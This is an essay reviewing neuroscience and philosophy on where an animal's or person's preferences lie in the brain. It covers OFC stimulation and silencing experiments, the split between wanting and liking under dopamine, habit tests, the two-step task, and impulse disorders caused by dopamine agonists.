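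Another referee asked why a disruption would push choices in one direction instead of making them more random, as strong currents do in experiments on how monkeys see movement. The referee also noted that currents of about 100 microamps usually excite brain tissue, and in some regions make a monkey move its eyes or arm, so it was odd to treat 50 microamps as exciting cells in one experiment and disrupting them in the other. Ballesta later attributed both shifts to currents that made the value cells more active. This explanation fits the experiment with simultaneous offers better than the one with the strong current, because it isn't obvious why more activity should count against an offer.

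The referee also suggested a more mundane explanation for the weaker current's effect. The juice with the wider range might have been the one the monkey usually picked. A monkey that couldn't evaluate either offer while the current was on might fall back on its usual choice, which would look like a shift towards the juice with the wider range.

### Disturbing the comparison without changing the values

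A strong current also made choices noisier when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. The monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so the current may have disturbed the comparison. But it might have done so through fibres leading elsewhere.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, tried again with only 5 to 15 microamps, which should affect little outside the OFC. They applied the current during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42, on a random half of the trials. The rate at which the monkeys would trade one juice for the other stayed much the same in both cases. Current applied during the second offer, though, made their choices noisier.

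For example, the monkey that picks six drops of Kool-Aid over one of water 79 percent of the time would do so only 66 percent of the time if a current halved the sharpness of its choices (*a*₁ in the formula for such experiments). It would still be indifferent between four drops of Kool-Aid and one of water.

Ballesta and colleagues argue by elimination that the current blurred the comparison between the values, rather than the values themselves or the movement that followed. If it had blurred the values, it should have done so during the first offer as well, but it did not. The monkey OFC does not seem to represent movements, and the monkeys responded as fast as before and completed as many trials. They were also no more likely than before to repeat their last choice or to favour one side.

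In 2020, a referee raised an objection that still applies. For the OFC to compare the offers, the first offer's value must still be available there when the second appears, but the cells that encode that value do not keep firing through the delay. Ballesta and colleagues replied that the connections between cells might hold the value, or that another region might. If another region holds it, the OFC takes part in the comparison but doesn't contain everything the monkey is comparing.

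### Silencing the OFC in rats and mice

In rodents, researchers can silence a brain region more completely. They use a virus to give its neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shine light into the region through a thin fibre. The light either switches the neurons off directly or switches on neighbouring cells that inhibit them. If the OFC is where animals work out what they prefer, silencing it should ruin their choices.

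Silencing the medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) seemed to make no difference to rats' choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) taught six rats to choose on touchscreens between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. On average, a rat would give up one pellet of the flavour it preferred for about 1.65 of the other. With the medial OFC silenced, that figure rose by 0.3 percent, and the rats' choices were no more variable. The group had already found the same when silencing the lateral OFC.

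Finding no effect is convincing only if the silencing worked and the experiment could have detected an effect. Gardner and colleagues calculated that their data rule out an average change of more than about a tenth in the rats' exchange rate. They also showed that silencing the same cells made the same rats give up sooner when each new pellet took more work than the last. They gave the virus seven or eight weeks to act before the choice experiment, and found no effect early or late in the eight weeks of testing that followed.

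Mice gave the opposite result. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing the lateral orbital area, which seems to correspond to the central OFC in monkeys, disrupted the choices of all seven mice tested. The mice chose between water and sugar water, with a smell indicating each offer. During silencing, the rate at which they would trade one drink for the other rose sharply in some sessions and fell sharply in others, and their choices became less consistent. Many mice relied on simple habits, such as licking on the same side every time. The light used for silencing had no effect on three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

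The mouse researchers blamed the earlier null result in the lateral OFC mostly on technique. The virus tends to work less reliably in rats, and the light-sensitive protein that Gardner's group used often silences a region less thoroughly. They also suspected that the rats had done the choice task before the virus had taken full effect. That explanation is less convincing for the later experiment on the medial OFC, because those rats had waited a long time for the virus to work. The rats' choices also didn't become noisier, as they should have if the average were hiding jumps that went up in some sessions and down in others.

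Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* that silencing the OFC disrupts such choices in rats as well as mice, which had been in doubt. Their rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon drinks, and a picture showed the flavour and amount of each. Silencing the ventrolateral OFC in 12 rats while they looked at the pictures made them less likely to pick the larger drink. A rat's preference for blackcurrant during silencing was also unrelated to its preference otherwise.

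| Experiment | Animals | Region silenced | Effect on choice | Practice with the pairs on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 6 rats | Medial OFC | None found | Had met every pair of flavours in training or testing |
| *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* | 7 mice | Lateral orbital area | Erratic exchange rates, noisier choices | At least five days on the full task |
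| Gore and colleagues | 12 rats | Ventrolateral OFC | Fewer large drinks, altered tastes | Met pairs only in test sessions |

Gore and colleagues think differences in training explain the conflict. Their rats learned about each picture on its own and saw pairs only when the experiment began, so they had to work out each choice. Rats that have encountered the same pairs many times may already know which option to choose. One of Gardner's referees had suggested something similar, because monkeys and people with damage in this area often have trouble only with new comparisons. Gardner and colleagues looked at roughly the first third of each session, when the pair was least familiar, and found no effect. But this was a weak test, because the rats had already encountered those flavours together.

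Training can't be the whole explanation, because silencing disrupted the mice's choices even after they had practised the full task for days. The three experiments also targeted different parts of the OFC. Weak silencing is now a less convincing explanation too, because Gore and colleagues disrupted rats' choices with a version of the protein that Gardner's group used, although theirs was adapted to silence nerve fibres instead of whole cells.

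Those fibres run from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum, a region deeper in the brain that helps to select actions. Silencing them in seven rats made the rats worse at choosing the larger drink but did not change their preference for blackcurrant or lemon. Silencing the striatum had the same effect, while silencing the fibres from the OFC to part of the thalamus had none. Signals about which side the rats would choose tended to appear in the OFC slightly before the striatum when they picked the larger drink, and in the reverse order when they picked the smaller one.

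So the amount of a drink and its flavour seem to influence a rat's choice by partly different routes. If the rat's liking for blackcurrant and its liking for more juice reach the choice by different paths, there may be no single place in the brain where its preference is located.

### Whether the preference survives

Gore and colleagues also showed the rats one picture at a time, with no choice to make. Rats normally respond faster when a picture promises a bigger drink, and they still did with the OFC silenced. They could therefore see the pictures, remember what they meant and care about the difference, and had trouble only when they had to choose. This is good evidence that their preference for more juice did not depend on the OFC at that moment. The evidence is weaker for flavour preferences, because the test compared drink sizes. Faster responses to a favourite flavour would have shown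 that those preferences survived too.

In most of the mouse sessions, trials with and without the light came in random order, so a mouse could choose erratically on a trial with the light and go back to trading water for sugar water at its usual rate on the next trial without it. Something in its brain must have preserved that rate while the cells were silent, perhaps the connections between those same cells. If a preference is a lasting disposition, then the light did not remove it, but the light may have stopped it from forming if a preference exists only while the animal is evaluating its options.

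The effects of electrical currents in monkeys are harder to interpret. Suppose a monkey normally takes one drop of water over three drops of Kool-Aid, but takes the Kool-Aid when the current is on. If its preference is in the value cells, the current briefly changed what it wanted, and it got what it wanted, much as in Zinke's machine. If its preference is somewhere else, the current made it choose the drink it liked less. Both descriptions fit the same choice and the same cell activity.

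Letting the monkey swap its drink once the current was off would help only a little, because a monkey that swapped might be correcting a mistake or might have changed its mind again. The patients who kept working for a food after eating their fill of it are easier to interpret, because they could also express their opinion of the food in another way, and that opinion conflicted with their behavior.

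## Experiments that separate wanting, liking and habit

The patients who kept working for a food after eating their fill of it had brain damage, but researchers have produced similar conflicts in healthy animals and sometimes in people. They do it by finding situations in which two processes that usually favour the same option favour different ones. If separate processes make a woman reach for a cigarette, enjoy it and plan to give up, an observer could find all three in her brain and still not know which was her preference. Her preference would then have more than one location, or we would need a rule for choosing among them.

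### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how Kent Berridge tested this on rats. Rats can't rate their food, but they stick out their tongues and lick at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should have stopped reacting this way to sweet tastes.

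Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, their facial expressions showed as much pleasure as those of normal rats. These expressions weren't just fixed reflexes, because the rats could learn to gape in disgust at a taste they had once liked. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them seem to like it any more.

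Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience rather than pleasure or learning. Incentive salience makes a reward, or a cue for one, attractive and hard to ignore. They put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks because it needn't involve a goal that anyone could state.

Some evidence suggests the same split in people. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward but not of how much they like it. In another experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one delivering salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. By the standards of revealed preference, they preferred the cocaine, though they would sincerely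 have denied it.

Rats can be made to seek out an object that hurts them. They normally avoid an electrified rod after one or two shocks. But when researchers used light to stimulate cells in the amygdala each time a rat encountered the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge report that the shocks stayed unpleasant and that the stimulation does not make rats like things more.

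*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats cases where wanting and liking diverge as exceptions. On this view, wanting normally works by changing how rewarding something is, and the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine. Wanting and liking may well diverge only rarely, but interference that changes one and leaves the other alone is still good evidence that they depend on different things in the brain.

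### A cue for disgusting salt

Someone might reply that wanting is just remembered liking. A rat would then approach a cue because good things had followed it before. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with a cue that had only ever predicted something disgusting. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson who developed the addiction theory with Berridge.)

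Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies act as if they were short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again.

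Mike Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work. If later rewards are ignored, a cue's value is its learned value plus log *κ*, where *κ* represents the current state of the brain. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. When *κ* is 1, log *κ* is 0 and the lever's value stays at −2. If *κ* rises to 50, the value becomes −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches. But a general rise in *κ* would make every cue more attractive, including the lever that predicted nothing, so the formula needs a *κ* that applies only to salt. Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brings back a memory of the salty taste, which the brain then re-evaluates.

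The experiment separates wanting from past liking, but not from present liking. More than 80 percent of the rats also made happy faces at the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state, so wanting and liking may have changed together. The conflict between this result and earlier experiments is more informative. In those, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not work for it when they first became short of sodium, and began to only after tasting it again. So a rat's response to a cue can reflect its new need while its choice of actions still reflects how bad the salt used to taste, and an observer would infer opposite preferences depending on which she tested.

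### Working for food that has lost its appeal

Habits can also keep an animal working for something after its appeal has gone. The usual test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then researchers make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then give the rat the lever again but withhold the food, so that it can't learn from the results of pressing. If the rat presses less than before, its pressing depended on what the food was worth to it. If it carries on, psychologists call the pressing a habit, a direct link from a situation to a response. In several experiments, moderately trained rats have stopped while overtrained rats have carried on.

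Habits are much harder to demonstrate in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported inducing them in volunteers who pressed keys to earn two snacks. After one day of training, people who had eaten their fill of one snack pressed less for it, but after three days of training, they kept pressing. However, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce habits in people by overtraining, and two other teams also failed to replicate Tricomi's result.

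Most participants in those two teams' experiments kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after only one day of training. Both teams thought the habit might already have formed by then, leaving nothing for more training to add. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, and they might have been saving it for later or pressing just to pass the time.

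The new experiment replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, participants saw a message that gold would now cost them money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 cut their pressing for gold sharply, and most of the rest cut it somewhat. More training seemed to make people less habitual. Of the 52 who trained for three days, 40 cut their pressing sharply, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

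The students who adjusted least also tended to dislike the gold less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data from the snack experiments. These are modest, so a failure to put people off the reward can't be the whole explanation. A loud warning about losing money may also be easier to act on than a full stomach. But the correlations are large enough that we can't safely say any one participant worked for food she didn't want.

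*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that another standard test also failed. In this test, experimenters change the rules so that responding prevents a reward instead of producing it. However, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave habitual responses under time pressure but responded according to their goals when they had longer to prepare. This suggests that people have habits and can usually override them.

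Robinson and Berridge think the devaluation test is also too crude. It counts any behavior that continues after its goal has lost value as a habit, but an intense craving could also keep the behavior going. They prefer an older idea of habit as something done automatically, without noticing, and illustrate it with a story told by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie. Guthrie was telling a visitor that eating an apple, as he had just done, was a good way to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He usually smoked after eating and had lit up without noticing. Addicts who have to find money and a dealer and make a deal every day, in changing circumstances, are not acting out of habit in this sense, because they can't rely on a fixed routine.

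### Cached and planned values

Two processes can also favor different actions when both serve the same goal. The brain can store a running score for each action based on how much reward it has brought before, or it can work out what each action is likely to lead to and how good that would be. Computer scientists call the first model-free learning and the second model-based planning. Stored scores take little computation to use but are slow to reflect changes. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that distinguishes the two processes, now known as the two-step task.

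*Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* uses a version in which the player picks one of two rockets, here called blue and green. The blue rocket flies to the red planet 70 percent of the time and to the purple planet 30 percent of the time, and the green rocket's odds are reversed. Each planet has two aliens, and the player picks one. Each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the player always has something to learn.

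Suppose the player starts by valuing everything at 0.5 and moves each value 40 percent of the way towards the latest result. She picks the blue rocket, it makes the rarer trip to the purple planet, and the alien she picks there gives a reward, which counts as 1.

Her cached score for the blue rocket rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because she took it and won. The green rocket stays at 0.5, so she should take blue again. If she plans, she raises the value of the alien on the purple planet to 0.7 instead and works out where each rocket is likely to take her:

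- Blue: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Green: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

So she should switch to green, which usually goes to the planet where she won. The two methods disagree only after a rare trip.

| Result of picking blue | Cached scores favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, win | Blue | Blue |
| Usual planet, no win | Green | Green |
| Rare planet, win | Blue | Green |
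| Rare planet, no win | Green | Blue |

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both methods. One way to model this is to take a weighted average of the two sets of values. In the example, the player switches to green only if planning gets more than about 71 percent of the weight.

Daw and colleagues' brain scans showed that a signal in the ventral striatum, which tracks how much better or worse things turn out than expected, reflected planned values as well as cached scores, in about the same mixture that best explained people's choices. This was surprising because many researchers had thought the signal used cached scores alone. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes prevailing theories as placing planning in parts of the prefrontal cortex and connected circuits, and habits further back or to the side. The scans suggest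 that even if the brain computes the two kinds of value separately, it then combines them.

The task also has a weakness as a measure of planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows by simulation that planning does not earn players more money in the original version, so a player who doesn't plan may be acting sensibly.

The player wants money whichever method determines her choice. An outdated score for the blue rocket is more like a false belief about how to get money than a competing desire. The two-step task is therefore good evidence that a choice can have several sources, but not that a person has several conflicting sets of preferences.

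### Compulsions caused by dopamine drugs

Parfit's imaginary injection, which creates a powerful desire without pleasure, has a rough counterpart in medicine. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for impulse control disorders in 3,090 patients. MDedge reported that 17 percent of those on dopamine agonists had at least one, compared with 7 percent of the others. Among patients on agonists, 7.2 percent had compulsive buying, 5.6 percent binge eating, 4.4 percent compulsive sexual behaviour and 3.5 percent problems with gambling. The rates among the others were 2.9, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.6 percent. A manufacturer supported the research, according to *More data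 on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* in NEJM Clinician. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in Luxembourg.

These figures count only people who had a problem when the researchers asked. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients for up to five years and found much higher rates.

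| Research | Patients | Took agonists | Did not | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues | 3,090 | 17% | 7% | Disorder at the time of an interview |
| Binck and colleagues | 470 | 15.4% | 6.9% | Positive answer to one item on a rating scale |
| Corvol and colleagues | 306 without a disorder at the start | 51.5% | 12.4% | New disorder within five years |

These patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent, rather than 12.4. But the disorders were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and they gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. Parkinson's disease itself is an unlikely cause, because Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated patients are less prone to such behaviour than other people. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's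 disease with impulse control disorders* found impulse control disorders in 12.7 percent of patients and 1.6 percent of people without the disease, and the risk again rose with the dose of agonists.

The rates show that the drugs change what people do, but not whether the patients enjoyed gambling more, so on their own they can't separate wanting from liking. Evidence that separates the two comes from a smaller group of patients who crave their medication and take far more of it than prescribed. These patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do. In one experiment, the more dopamine it released in their brains, the more they said they wanted it, but how much they said they liked it didn't rise with the dopamine.

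### Candidates for the preference

If a patient taking an agonist gambles away her savings and is horrified when she comes off the drug, most people would say she never really preferred to gamble. Defending that answer requires a view about which process in her brain represents her real preference. *The Neuroscience of Desire*, an essay from 2011, described a lively debate about whether the brain's valuation systems compete to control action or all feed into one final valuation. A single final valuation would be an obvious candidate, but in this patient it would presumably have favoured gambling.

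The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gave a different answer in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Desires usually move people to act, bring them pleasure when fulfilled, and play a part in learning from rewards. Schroeder argues that the role in learning is what a desire is, and that action and pleasure are only its usual effects. Roughly, a woman desires to be on the train if her brain treats being on it as a reward, which means that representing herself as on the train tends to produce the signal that drives this kind of learning. He thinks the dopamine system produces that signal in humans.

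The theory is attractive partly because it allows that someone too ill to act, or too depressed to feel pleasure, can still want things. It also partly answers the example of the smoker, which seemed to show that whatever drives learning can't be what a person wants. Schroeder could say that nicotine imitates the signal of a fulfilled desire without fulfilling one. But after enough cigarettes, the sight of a packet is enough to set off the signal, and it becomes harder to say how the imitation differs from the real signal.

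Berridge and Robinson's work raises another difficulty for Schroeder's theory, because they deny that dopamine's main function is to drive learning. Schroeder could accept the salt-lever result, since his theory requires only that the thought of salt would now produce the dopamine signal, not that the rat has already learned from it. But if the signal turned out not to drive learning, he would have to locate desire elsewhere in the brain or give up the link between desire and learning.

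Other philosophers object that learning does not seem essential to desire. If an injury left a mother unable to learn from rewards, she would not obviously stop wanting her children to be safe. A defender can reply that science sometimes discovers what a familiar thing is made of, as it did with water. But that worked for water because a single substance explained all its familiar properties. If motivation, pleasure and learning can occur separately, it isn't clear that any one of them should be called "desire" rather than the others.

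Another candidate is the goal-directed system, which stops a rat from working for food it no longer wants. This system fits the idea of a preference as a ranking of states of the world, because it represents outcomes and selects actions to achieve them. Equating preferences with this system correctly excludes Guthrie's absent-minded cigarette but not the addict's craving, since an addict who plans all day to get heroin is pursuing a goal as skilfully as anyone.

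We can also ask which of her goals a person endorses. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Tomasik relies on a similar idea in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He thinks liking should usually count for more than wanting, and guesses that people who want something without liking it would mostly prefer not to want it.

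But reflection can go wrong too. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in, and thinks himself wicked for not doing so. Few readers would say that Huck's real preference was to turn Jim in. A dopamine drug could also affect reflection. Robinson and Berridge say that this kind of compulsion distorts how people choose rather than forcing them to act against their choices. A patient might therefore endorse her gambling while on the drug and reject it afterwards, and an observer would have to decide which of her reflections to believe.

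### Counting the losing votes

Tomasik also considers not picking a single system. He compares the brain to an election in which some groups of neurons push for one action and some for another, and the larger coalition wins. If 55 percent of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment online and 45 percent are for going to sleep, the preference for staying up is weak, with a margin of only 10 points. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a much larger margin, with far more votes cast.

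He thinks that counting the losing votes separately usually makes no difference, because 55 for and 45 against leaves 10 either way. That is true if staying up and going to sleep are the only possibilities. But if someone offered to answer the comment for her and she could go to bed, all 100 percent might be satisfied. An observer who had recorded only a preference of 10 for staying up could not tell how valuable that offer was. The losing votes also matter to anyone who thinks that leaving a preference unfulfilled does more harm than fulfilling an equally strong one does good.

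Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre sends a signal that is reversed before it reaches the part that controls action, so the mind pursues what makes it suffer. He would side with the emotional centre. That seems right for the rats that kept returning to the electrified rod, whose case is similar. But his answer assumes that the signal before the reversal expresses the mind's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the reversed sign therefore also arises inside the head. A wiring diagram would show where the sign changes, but not which side of the change to trust.

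Nobody knows how to combine the activity of different neurons into a measure of preference, either. Counting active neurons would work poorly, since many neurons that encode value in the orbitofrontal cortex fire less when an option gets better.

Tomasik is wary of letting anyone act on such a count. He imagines a person who refuses a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, although her neurons would, on the whole, accept it. His intuition is that we should not force the kick on her, even if he feels a little sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. He is more inclined to interfere when someone agrees to a kick that her neurons would dislike more than they would enjoy the park. But he points out that an outsider's guess about what someone's brain really wants could easily be less accurate than her own, and that power to override people on these grounds would breed resentment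 and attract authoritarian leaders. The dispute over human habits is a good reason to share his caution, since experts with full records of people's key presses for a snack could not agree on whether those people wanted it.

If the brain systems that lose out in a choice have preferences of their own, a person can act exactly as she chooses and still leave some preferences unfulfilled. Suppose a woman who is giving up smoking walks past a tobacconist. She has made no mistake, and nothing prevented her from going in, but if her craving is a preference, it has gone unfulfilled. An observer could accept this and still assume that she always chooses what is best by her considered ranking, as long as the observer didn't also assume that the ranking includes everything she wants.

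Not every process that loses out in a choice counts as a preference. A habit links a situation to a response without representing an outcome, so when someone overrides it, the world cannot fail to match it. A cached score ranks actions, but only as ways of getting a reward, so nothing is missing if another action brings the same reward. Liking, at least in the rats, is a reaction to a taste already in the mouth. Incentive salience looks more like a preference because it draws an animal towards particular things, but its object can be hard to identify. The rats short of sodium gnawed a metal lever, and it would be odd to say they got what they wanted when they reached it.

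There is also a risk of counting the same want twice. Someone who takes a cheap, dark flat over an expensive, sunny one still likes sunshine, but her ranking of the two flats already includes that liking, and she got the flat she ranked higher. An observer who claims she has a further, unfulfilled preference would have to show that her liking for sunshine was shut out of the decision rather than outweighed in it. This is easy to believe of a rat whose amygdala is being stimulated with light, and may be true of some patients on dopamine agonists, but it is much harder to show for a tired woman who stays up to answer a comment.
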